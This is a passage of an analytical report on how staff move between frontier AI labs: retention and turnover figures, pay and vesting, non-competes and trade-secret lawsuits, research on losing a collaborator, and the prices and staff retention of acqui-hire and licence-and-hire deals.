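
### Arrivals and departures at Meta

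Meta has been much worse at keeping the researchers who created Llama. The first Llama paper, published in February 2023, had 14 authors, and by August 2025 only three still worked at Meta, according to Jackson. That is a loss of about 46% a year. Fourteen people is a tiny sample, and rivals had strong reasons to recruit them, but the difference from AlphaFold is large enough to matter.

Meta was hiring from almost every other lab. It took a fifth of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 and at least 11 of those who left xAI that spring. It also hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. In the year to August 2025, two engineers joined Meta for each one who left, according to SignalFire data reported in Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).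 Zeki put the ratio for researchers at 3 to 1 in 2025.

Neither ratio shows how long the new recruits stayed. Several prominent researchers Meta hired for its superintelligence lab soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios. Tulloch, one of the best-paid, stayed less than a year. Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company*, citing anonymous sources in Semafor, says he waited to leave until Meta had released its new family of models. A two-year retention rate for these recruits can't be calculated until the second half of 2027, and even then it may be impossible to distinguish them from other Meta staff on LinkedIn.

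### Errors in the public record

People often update their profiles months after they change jobs, so the most recent exits are the most likely to be missing. The delay is longer at DeepMind, which has reportedly used contracts to bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while still paying them. These researchers may appear to be employees long after they have stopped working. DeepMind's ratio for the summer of 2026 could therefore be even lower than 2 to 1.

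Lists made from news reports have a different problem, since journalists mostly write about famous people. Keenable's *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* lists 36 moves between eight labs from January 2025 to early September 2026, 18 from DeepMind and 18 from the other seven combined. But xAI lost at least 18 people to Meta and Thinking Machines in one spring, and Thinking Machines lost several more to OpenAI, so the list must have missed many of these moves. Keenable itself calls the list "not a census". DeepMind's share may reflect how well known its researchers are more than how many leave.

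Even the number of technical staff at a lab is uncertain. Revelio Labs classifies 29% of Anthropic's employees as engineers, while Anthropic's own data show 56% of its staff in technical departments, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian summary of a study the company published in October. Anthropic has about 4,700 employees, so these shares imply roughly 1,400 and 2,700 people. Even with an exact count of technical departures, an outsider could be wrong about the exit rate by a factor of two.

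A headcount also gives every person the same weight, so Shazeer leaving DeepMind changes the count by one, just as hiring a graduate into a first job does. The mix of new staff can change a lot without affecting the ratio. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27% to 9%, so 22 hires in 2026 brought in considerably more experience than 22 hires at the start of 2025.

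## Why researchers leave, and what their departure costs

Researchers leave frontier labs for money, but also because they want to work on something else or doubt that their employer can win. Nobody has measured how much their departure hurts a lab. In other fields, people who lost an important collaborator later produced roughly 5–15% less. That loss is too small and too gradual to explain why a lab falls behind within a year.

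The evidence on motives comes mostly from interviews, lawsuits and public statements. Nolan spoke to three current and two former DeepMind employees, who cited cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, poor morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Five anonymous accounts can't show which reason matters most, and contracts discourage others from speaking. Some DeepMind researchers in Britain signed a clause that forbids them to criticise Google for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. In October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but existing contracts still contain it.

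### Pay and signing offers

In July 2025 Meta began offering researchers at rival labs as much as $300 million over four years, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. The offers included large cash bonuses and money to replace the shares a recruit would lose by leaving. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, reportedly received a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Apple didn't try to match it.

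Such pay can make sense for a company with enough chips. The largest packages come to $75 million a year, enough to rent about 4,300 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. Meta's AI lab had the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, so a researcher who made them half a percent more productive would be worth the money. One good idea can help much more. At Reflection AI, replacing a single small program shortened every training step by 10%.

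High pay is better at attracting people than at keeping them. Andrew Tulloch at first turned down a package from Meta that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined and stayed for less than a year. xAI hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta, although Musk called Meta's offers "insane" and refused to compete on those terms. He told recruits that xAI's shares had more room to grow, so some of them may have preferred a riskier chance of becoming rich.

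Some researchers also think they have only a few years to earn this much. They worry that AI systems will take over more of the work of developing models and weaken their bargaining power, according to Axios. A financial adviser told Axios that even clients with a lot of company stock often ask what they would do if their lucrative careers ended.

### Vesting, share sales and listings

Labs pay their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them gradually, typically over four years. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $4 million that vest evenly. Leaving after a year means giving up $3 million, or $15 million if the share price has risen fivefold. A rival has to offer at least that much to compensate. Meta removed this obstacle by paying recruits for the shares they lost.

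Anthropic kept more of its early recruits than OpenAI did. The companies' rising value can't easily explain the difference, since it should have helped both keep their staff. Belief in Anthropic's mission may explain some of it.

OpenAI responded to the recruiters by speeding up vesting for new employees and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Faster vesting makes a job offer more attractive, but it also means employees soon have fewer unvested shares to lose if they leave.

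Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so an employee who has just sold has one less reason to delay leaving. The SF Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025) describes Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on Grok. According to xAI's lawsuit, Li sold nearly $7 million of shares in the summer of 2025 and resigned three days after the last of the money became available. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, so the sale probably affected when he left more than whether he left.

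A planned stock market listing attracts staff, who may leave once they can sell their shares. DeepMind staff told Nolan that shares in companies about to list were part of the appeal of OpenAI and Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Amodei has worried about new recruits joining Anthropic for the money instead of the mission. Anthropic listed in November 2026. Newly listed companies usually stop employees from selling their shares for several months, so any wave of departures would probably start in 2027. OpenAI was still preparing to list that autumn and could keep offering recruits shares at a private valuation.

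### Research, mission and the chance of winning

Axios reports that top researchers say they care about access to compute, influence over what the lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Compute alone doesn't keep them. xAI had spare chips when it lost its researchers in the spring of 2026, while people kept joining Anthropic even though it was short of compute. Spare chips are of little use to a researcher who can't get approval for an experiment or doesn't believe in the project.

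DeepMind's shift from open research to products is the best-documented change in working conditions. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." In 2025, DeepMind introduced a stricter internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some that it considered strategically sensitive. In the year to July 2026, it reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors, some of them to Gemini.

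Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, noted that DeepMind's hiring figures worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. But 39% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep their most valuable methods secret. These people can't have moved mainly for the freedom to publish such methods. The restrictions are a more likely motive for people who started their own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou had left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. With that much money available, a researcher who dislikes a lab's priorities can now start a company instead of staying or joining a rival.

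Some people leave because they object to what their employer does. Two DeepMind researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned in the autumn of 2026 over Google's military work. Others at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned publicly over the dangers of AI. Public resignations get a lot of attention, but they are few compared with the number of people who change labs.

Workload is harder to assess as a reason for leaving. Lilian Weng said being a co-founder of Thinking Machines was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. xAI made intensity part of its appeal, and Musk advertised a "hyper merit-based" culture. In July 2025, the month he resigned, Li praised what a small group "working with extreme focus and intensity" could achieve.

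When judging the effects of turnover, the most important motive for leaving is doubt that the lab can win, because departures are then a result of the lab's decline. Such doubt also affects start-ups. Renbarger and Weber (2026) suggest in *AI Talent Wars a Wildcard for Founders & Investors as Valuations Soar* that two other co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, may have gone back to OpenAI because it offered a more certain reward.

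### Non-competes in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where most of the leading American labs have offices, *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids such clauses, with a few exceptions, as it does any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* extends this to contracts signed elsewhere and lets employees sue an employer who tries to enforce one. A British court might still enforce a British contract, so a DeepMind researcher in London can't rely on Californian law just because the new job is in San Francisco.

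DeepMind has used non-competes in Britain. *Η Google πληρώνει υπαλλήλους στην ΑΙ για να μην εργάζονται*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, cites two former employees who said that six months was common, even for people working on Gemini, and that some senior researchers had to wait a year. DeepMind paid them while they waited, and Google called the practice standard for the market. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director then at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that desperate DeepMind employees asked him every week how to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

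Making departing researchers wait before they work elsewhere protects a lab because knowledge of AI methods goes out of date quickly. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, other labs will need only about a third as much compute for the same result by the end of a six-month wait. If methods improve threefold a year, they will need a little under 60% as much. The wait also hurts the researchers, because the field advances while they are away.

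English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. The law sets no maximum length and does not generally require the employer to pay the employee while the non-compete applies, according to Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026). In October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation after more than 20 start-up founders complained that the clauses slowed their hiring. One of them, Alan Chang, had waited six months for his chief technology officer to join, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). The government plans to publish details in early 2027. It has not decided whether to ban the clauses or limit their length, or whether the rules will cover existing contracts, according to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026).

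### What trade-secret law covers

Trade-secret law applies in California too, so a departing researcher may take general skill and experience to a rival, but not confidential files or secret methods. But a lab has trouble winning a case against the rival, as xAI found when it sued OpenAI in September 2025.

xAI accused Li of copying confidential documents before he resigned, and claimed that he had admitted it. It also argued that OpenAI wanted what he knew because it was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and other training methods, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked for it and that it had never acquired xAI's secrets.

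Judge Rita Lin first dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had shown only that eight of its employees left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. In June she dismissed an amended version and did not allow xAI to try again. She found that asking job candidates about past projects was routine in hiring and did not show that OpenAI had encouraged Li to steal anything.

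Some American states let a company argue that a former employee could not do the new job without using its secrets. California does not recognise this argument, known as inevitable disclosure, as OpenAI's lawyers Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025) pointed out in xAI's lawsuit. A company suing there therefore needs evidence that the rival received the secret and used it. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how xAI could have proved use even if the case had continued. A finished model doesn't reveal which training method produced it, so xAI would have needed OpenAI's internal code and records.

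Apple has got further in its case against OpenAI, which concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. It sued in July 2026, after hundreds of its employees had moved to OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said that hiring them was legal in California but that using confidential documents they had taken would be "a problem for OpenAI", according to Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026).

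In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to side with Apple on an injunction. OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information during the case and to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence (The Straits Times, *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*). OpenAI denies the accusations. On 27 November it countersued, accusing Apple of learning OpenAI's product plans from an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*).

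### What a lab loses

The law mostly protects what someone can copy or write down. Much of a researcher's value lies in tacit knowledge, the know-how they have never put into words. An engineer who has watched a large training run fail may recognise the same fault in minutes, while a newcomer could lose days to a hidden fault like the broken network card that once hung Reflection AI's job. Researchers also remember which promising ideas failed, and labs rarely publish those failures.

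A rival can gain a lot from such memories. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute outside its final training runs. If a former employee helped another lab avoid repeating just 1% of that work, the lab would save about $45 million. OpenAI would still have its results, but its rival would have caught up more cheaply.

The old lab also loses time. A project may stop until someone else understands it, and colleagues may wonder whether to leave too. Axios notes that labs repeatedly pay to recruit or keep the same small group of people. Good records reduce these losses. Labs where AI agents write most of the code may lose less than they once did, because the agents' instructions and results are already recorded.

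Even moderate turnover breaks up many working relationships. If a researcher has five close colleagues and each has a 12% chance of leaving in a year, roughly DeepMind's rate, there is a 47% chance that at least one will leave. At OpenAI's rate of about 20%, the chance is 67%. This assumes that people leave independently, but friends often leave together, so some teams lose several people while others lose nobody.

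### Evidence from scientists and inventors

A simple comparison of teams that lost people with teams that didn't would be misleading, because people choose when to leave. Economists have got around this by studying deaths. They compare people who lost a collaborator with similar people who did not:

*effect = change in output after a collaborator's death − change over the same period for similar people whose collaborator lived*

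*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. It tracked the output of 5,267 of their coauthors at American medical schools, counting papers and giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. The coauthors' output fell by 5–8% and did not recover, though the decline became statistically significant only after three or four years. Each scientist had 47 coauthors on average, so each death led to a loss equal to the output of about two to four coauthors, in addition to the scientist's own.

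The coauthors seem to have suffered because they missed the star's ideas, rather than because they had lost a powerful friend. Those who worked on topics similar to the star's lost more, while those whose star had links to the committees that award research grants did no worse than the others. Most of the coauthors had not written a paper with the star for years, so the study is weak evidence of what happens when a team loses someone it works with every day.

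*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) comes closer to that situation. It uses American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the death, their surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than similar inventors and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The gap grew gradually, partly because new inventions take years.

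Most of this loss came from inventions the two people could no longer make together. It was larger when they had collaborated for longer or shared more of their patents, which suggests that people learn over time to work well together. Jaravel and colleagues call the value of this relationship team-specific capital. The loss also depended on seniority. Inventors in the lowest quarter of earnings lost about $6,600 a year when the co-inventor who died was in the top quarter, and $2,700 when the co-inventor was also in the lowest. Inventors in the top quarter had no measurable loss when a co-inventor from the lowest quarter died.

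Other inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the person who died produced slightly more patents after the death, perhaps because they got a promotion or resources that would have gone to the deceased. A researcher's departure may therefore slow one team a lot without slowing the whole lab much.

The production function for AI research gives a rough estimate of the effect. If every researcher at a lab lost a close collaborator at the same time and became 15% less productive, while compute stayed the same, research effort would fall by about 8%. This assumes equal weights on compute and labour, and holds whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 2.58. If progress is proportional to effort, after a year the lab would be about a month behind where it would otherwise have been. The ten best models of 2025 were within four or five months of one another, so a month's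 delay could change the order but would rarely take a lab out of the leading group.

The loss to a lab could be larger, because researchers at a lab depend on each other more than scattered academics do and AI projects move faster than patents. It could also be smaller, because a rich lab can hire a replacement or move someone from another team. Death also ends a collaboration, whereas researchers who leave together can continue theirs elsewhere. When Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed John Jumper to Anthropic, DeepMind lost what the three had learned about working together, and Anthropic may have gained it.

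### How much rivals learn

Hiring someone doesn't guarantee that a company will learn what that person knows. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to gain the engineers' knowledge if it was less tied to its existing technology, if their expertise was far from its own, and if they worked outside its main field.

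A Gemini engineer who joins OpenAI to train language models does not meet the study's last two conditions. By that standard, moves between frontier labs should transfer less knowledge than the pay packages suggest, because the labs already know most of the same things. But patents probably don't capture the small, secret improvements that matter in AI training. A trick that saves 5% of the compute is a minor invention, but it would be worth $50 million on a billion-dollar training budget. Jumper's expertise in protein structure is further from Anthropic's usual work, so his move fits the study's conditions better if he works on biology there.

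Knowledge can also flow back to the company that lost the employee. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor companies became more likely to cite another company's patents after losing employees to it. Former colleagues probably stay in touch, and a company may pay more attention to work by people it knows. AI labs have fewer patents to read, so they would learn mainly from published papers and private conversations, and confidentiality agreements limit both.

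### Whether turnover causes decline

Labs that lose many researchers often do badly, but the bad results may come first. Employees see internal test scores and delays long before the public does, and those with the best prospects elsewhere can leave early. xAI had trouble using its chips in 2025, before the wave of departures in the spring of 2026. The departures can't have caused that trouble, though they may have made things worse.

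OpenAI is the clearest example of a lab that has done well despite high turnover. It has lost about a fifth of its staff each year, and its chief scientist and chief technology officer both left to start companies. It released GPT-5 in 2025 and the GPT-6 models in 2026, all among the best available. It also hired people much faster than it lost them, and it won back several former employees. A lab can therefore stay at the frontier despite heavy losses if it can replace people, though OpenAI might have been further ahead without those losses.

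*Markets for Inventors* found that the quality of an inventor's work at IBM helped predict whether another company would hire that inventor away. If AI labs also lose their better researchers, the number of departures understates the damage. Comparing teams that lost people with teams that didn't would also be unreliable, because the teams would have differed before anyone left.

Separating cause from effect would take monthly records of who worked on each team, how much compute the team had, and how much its work improved the lab's models. If progress had already slowed before people left, turnover would be a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. A study could also look for departures that had little to do with a team's performance, for example by comparing teams in which many people's shares happened to vest in the same month with teams in which few did.

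Britain's planned reform could provide another test if it applies to existing contracts. DeepMind's researchers in London would find it easier to join a rival, while little would change for those in California. If more researchers then left in London and their teams fell behind similar ones in California, turnover would be the likely cause. Only Google has the records to make that comparison.

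## How labs buy small teams, and whether the teams stay

A lab can keep close colleagues together by hiring a whole team at once, usually from a start-up. It can buy the start-up, or it can license the technology and hire only the people it wants. Either way, the price can reach tens of millions of dollars per person. In studies of earlier acquisitions, people who joined through an acquisition left sooner than ordinary recruits. There is also little public evidence that a team hired in either way has improved a frontier model.

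### Buying a company for its staff

In an acqui-hire, a lab buys a start-up mainly to employ its staff. It offers jobs to the people it wants and usually shuts down the product. All the shareholders sell, and the lab pays them according to the shares they hold, so investors get some money, as do employees with shares, even those the lab doesn't hire.

*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) traces the custom of buying a whole company, instead of just hiring its best engineers, to Silicon Valley in the 2010s. Founders gained more prestige from selling a company than from quitting one, and they wanted their investors to feel fairly treated. Engineers also saved tax, because money for their shares counted as a capital gain instead of wages.

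Anthropic bought Vercept, a start-up of about nine people, in February 2026. Three of Vercept's founders joined Anthropic with their team, and the company announced that it would shut down Vy, its AI agent that operates a computer, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic acquires Vercept to give Claude sharper eyes*. Anthropic did not disclose the price. Vercept had raised more than $50 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude's computer use features* (2026).

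OpenAI took even less from Convogo, whose software helped executive coaches write reports on their clients. In January 2026 it hired the three co-founders, paying in shares, but did not buy the product or the intellectual property, according to Sharma, in *OpenAI Acqui-Hires Convogo Startup Team to Boost AI Cloud Push*. Databases nonetheless count the deal as an acquisition. Convogo wound down its service.

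### Licensing the technology and hiring the people

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a start-up's founders and the engineers it wants, and pays the start-up to license its technology. The licence is often non-exclusive, so the start-up can still sell the same rights to others. The start-up continues to exist and keeps its name, its product and the rest of its staff.

Google made such a deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI programming tools, on 11 July 2025, after OpenAI failed to buy the company. Google paid $2.4 billion and took no shares. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and roughly 40 others moved to Google, according to Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition*. Most of the 250 employees stayed at Windsurf under an interim chief executive. Three days later another AI programming company, Cognition, agreed to buy Windsurf's product,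 brand, customer base and intellectual property. Windsurf's customers, unlike Convogo's, therefore kept their product.

Reports differ on what the $2.4 billion covered. *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal* (Cai, Hu and Lamba) describes all of it as licence fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* says it also included several years of pay for the people Google hired. The difference matters to everyone else at Windsurf because pay goes only to the people who move, while the company pays out the licence fee to shareholders as a dividend (Walker 2025, *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*).

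Suppose investors own 60% of a start-up, the founders 25% and other employees 15%. If a lab buys the company for $1 billion, they receive $600 million, $250 million and $150 million. If the lab instead pays $500 million for a licence and $500 million to the people it hires, the investors get only $300 million and the other employees share $75 million, though the lab spends the same amount. Real contracts often entitle some investors to be paid first. Employees who have not yet turned their options into shares may get nothing.

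Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) later described the arrangements in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft hired almost the whole team, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It licensed Inflection's technology and paid the company and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. It also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of its new employees for technical support. Inflection appointed new managers and turned to selling its technology to businesses.

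Most of the figures below come from Fridman (2026), in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*.

| Buyer and start-up | Payment | What the payment bought | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | $650 million | Licence ($620 million) and waiver of claims ($30 million) | Nearly all of about 70 staff |
| Amazon, Adept | Undisclosed | Licence | Founders and nearly two thirds of staff |
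| Google, Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Licence | Founders and 30 staff |
| Amazon, Covariant | $380 million | Licence | Founders and about a quarter of staff |
| Meta, Scale AI | About $14 billion | 49% of the shares | Chief executive and some top engineers |
| Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Licence, and possibly pay | Two founders and roughly 40 staff |
| Nvidia, Groq | – | Licence | Founder, other leaders and engineers |

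Meta's deal with Scale AI was a hybrid, because Meta bought almost half of the company. Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected to receive $2.5 billion, while Adept's investors got back only the $414 million they had put in. Groq designs chips for inference, and its founder, Jonathan Ross, helped create Google's TPU.

The returns at Inflection are harder to work out. Hutchinson cites an estimate that early investors would receive 1.5 times their $225 million investment and later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. That adds up to about $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. Unless Inflection had more than $1 billion left to distribute, the estimate must include the value of shares that the investors kept.

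### How often each lab buys

OpenAI had bought three companies before 2025. It bought eight that year and another seven by mid-April 2026, according to AI Central's *Staying the Course* (2026). The research firm PitchBook counted Convogo as OpenAI's ninth acquisition in a year, which is consistent with those figures.

Many of these companies were tiny, such as Hiro Finance, a personal-finance start-up with about ten people. Others were much larger. OpenAI paid more than $6 billion for io, designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up, and $1.1 billion for Statsig. It bought Astral and Promptfoo, which make tools for programmers, to improve its coding agent Codex. Sharma reports that OpenAI has shut down most of the products it bought, or absorbed parts of them, but that io's development has continued.

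AI Central counts two acquisitions by Anthropic in 2025 and one, Vercept, in the first three and a half months of 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced the Vercept deal, it mentioned only one earlier purchase, Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript. In the other deal AI Central counts, Anthropic may have hired a team without buying its company. OpenAI's total also includes borderline cases, such as Convogo and OpenClaw, an open-source project whose creator joined OpenAI.

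Acquisitions supply only a small share of a lab's new staff. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic grew by more than 2,800 people in the year to June 2026, and Vercept's team made up about 0.3% of that increase. A small team may still matter if it has a rare skill, but it can't do much about a general shortage of researchers.

Google and Meta have mostly made licence-and-hire deals or bought large stakes in this market. Meta has also hired founders after failing to buy their companies. Verdict reports that Daniel Gross joined Meta after it tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and that Andrew Tulloch was rumoured to have joined after Thinking Machines rejected a similar bid.

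### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX acquired a large business as well as a team when it bought Anysphere, the company behind the AI coding assistant Cursor, for $60 billion in August 2026. Cursor had about $2.6 billion in annualised revenue from businesses, according to Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal*. SpaceX paid about 23 times that amount, in shares, which left the cash from its stock market listing free for other uses.

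In April, SpaceX had acquired the right to either buy Cursor or pay it $10 billion to "work together", according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). If SpaceX would otherwise have paid the $10 billion, buying Cursor for $60 billion cost it only $50 billion more. Cursor had reportedly been discussing a new investment at a $50 billion valuation, so the price may have been less extravagant than it looks.

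SpaceX needed customers as well as engineers. Few businesses used its AI products, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor already sold to many professional programmers. SpaceX therefore had good reason to keep Cursor available, whereas OpenAI had little to gain from running software for executive coaches.

Cursor said in its statement on the deal that it expected access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor was also buying start-ups. It had acquired Graphite in December 2025, and the day before SpaceX completed the purchase, it announced that Firetiger had joined it.

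### The price per person

For a deal with a known headcount, a rough price per person is:

*price per person = (total payment − value of the licence) ÷ people hired*

Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and about 42 people from Windsurf, including Mohan and Chen. That is about $57 million per person if the licence was worth nothing to Google, or about $29 million if it was worth half the total. Some of that money may also be salary and shares that Google would have had to give any recruit.

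OpenAI had valued Windsurf at $3 billion, or about $12 million for each of its 250 employees. Google paid 80% as much for about a sixth of the staff, and got neither the customers nor ownership of the product. At Inflection, where nearly everyone moved, Microsoft paid about $9 million per person. Google must have thought that a few people accounted for most of Windsurf's value, or that it had to keep other companies from hiring them.

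The Windsurf payment averaged $57 million across 42 people, which was large even for AI recruitment, though some of Meta's reported offers to individual researchers were higher. The whole deal cost about as much as two months of DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025. This assumes a price of $1 per hour for the computing power of an H100, at which DeepMind's compute would cost about $14 billion a year. Google probably pays less than $1.

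### Why labs pay so much

A licence-and-hire deal is fast because the companies have no merger agreement to negotiate and, if they believe merger law doesn't apply, no official approval to wait for. Hutchinson notes that significant American merger investigations now take nearly a year on average. But a formal purchase can also be quick. SpaceX completed the Cursor deal two months after announcing it, and the companies were already developing models together while they waited.

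A team that has worked together can also start sooner than a group of strangers. Kim (2018), in *Organizational Mismatch*, adds that outsiders often can't tell which members made a team successful. A buyer that hires the whole team doesn't have to guess, but it may also hire people who contributed little.

Keeping a team together can't by itself justify a price many times higher than ordinary pay, though. If moving a team intact prevents the 15% loss of output that Jaravel and colleagues found among inventors whose collaborators had died, each person produces about 18% more than they would without their colleagues. A buyer would need to expect a much larger benefit or value something besides the team's work.

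A company may gain a lot by keeping a team away from a competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) models two rival companies that could each buy a start-up from an unrelated market. A company may buy the team even if the purchase itself loses money, because it would lose more if its rival got the team, which the paper calls talent hoarding. Google's deal with Windsurf resembles this because a rival, OpenAI, had also wanted the company. But OpenAI's attempt had already failed, and Google may simply have wanted the engineers.

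*Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) describes a different advantage. If a start-up and a large company are the only two employers that need a certain skill, the large company can buy the start-up, close it, and pay the specialists less because no other employer needs their skill. This describes the market for well-known AI researchers poorly, since several labs compete for them and their pay has risen. It may fit people with a narrower specialism better.

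The licensed technology probably explains little of the price. The CMA noted that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it. Microsoft told the CMA it needed the licence so that Inflection's former employees could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. Hutchinson sees the fee mainly as a way to compensate investors, who might otherwise sue the founders for abandoning the company. People who worked on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal they didn't know what Google would do with the technology it had licensed from Character.AI.

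### Whether acquired staff stay

Kim's research is the most detailed evidence on how long acquired staff stay. He used American census records to study 3,700 purchases of young technology companies between 1990 and 2011. His final sample had 230,000 employees of those start-ups and 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly in the same year. For his main comparison, he matched acquired employees with direct hires of the same gender and similar age and earnings. Everyone was new to the buyer, so differences in length of service could not affect the result.

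In the first year after the purchase, 34% of acquired employees left, compared with 12% of direct hires. The gap later narrowed, because many of those who disliked their new employer had already left. Higher earners were especially likely to leave, so the number of departures understates what the buyer lost.

Kim's explanation is that acquired employees rarely choose their new employer. Founders and investors agree the sale, and the rest of the staff end up at a company they never applied to. To test this, he measured how entrepreneurial each company was by the share of its former employees who later joined other young companies. Acquired staff were about 50% more likely to leave in the first year if their start-up was more entrepreneurial than the buyer. A similar mismatch made little difference for direct hires, presumably because they knew what they were joining.

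The records don't show whether people resigned or lost their jobs. Kim tried to limit this problem by leaving out anyone who spent less than two quarters with the buyer. Acquired workers who left were about as likely to become unemployed as other leavers, which suggests that dismissals don't explain most of the gap. *Acquired employees versus hired employees* (Ng and Stuart, 2022) reached a similar result from different data, more than 30 million CVs.

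How well these findings apply to AI labs depends on the deal. Kim's main analysis excluded founders, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's Convogo deal, which involved only founders. In a licence-and-hire deal, each person chooses to accept a job offer, so the lack of choice that Kim blames for the departures is mostly absent. His results apply better to Cursor, because most of its employees presumably had no say in the sale to SpaceX. SpaceX completed the purchase in August 2026, so there are no first-year retention figures yet.

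High turnover would raise the price per person further. If Google lost 12% of the Windsurf group in the first year, it would have paid about $65 million for each person who stayed. If it lost 34%, the rate for acquired employees, it would have paid $87 million.

Some of the losses are avoidable. In a later version of the study, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found a smaller gap when the founders stayed, when employees had worked at the start-up for longer, and when the buyer ran the start-up as a separate unit. Buyers with more acquisition experience also kept more of the staff. But a lab that wants a team to work on its main model can hardly keep it separate, because the team has to use the lab's code and compete for its chips.

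Some of those who leave become competitors. Another study by Kim, *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020), found that being acquired substantially increased the rate at which a start-up's employees founded their own companies. One reason may be that the new owner has little interest in their ideas.

The founders hired in the largest AI deals have a mixed record of staying. Noam Shazeer returned to Google from Character.AI in August 2024 and left for OpenAI 22 months later, in June 2026. Suleyman was still Microsoft's AI chief in December 2026, more than two and a half years after leaving Inflection, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who came to Meta from Scale AI in June 2025, was still its AI chief in November 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop: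 AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026). Suleyman and Wang got senior jobs that few other recruits could expect, so the fact that they stayed is little evidence that the engineers who came with them did too.

### Whether bought teams improve models

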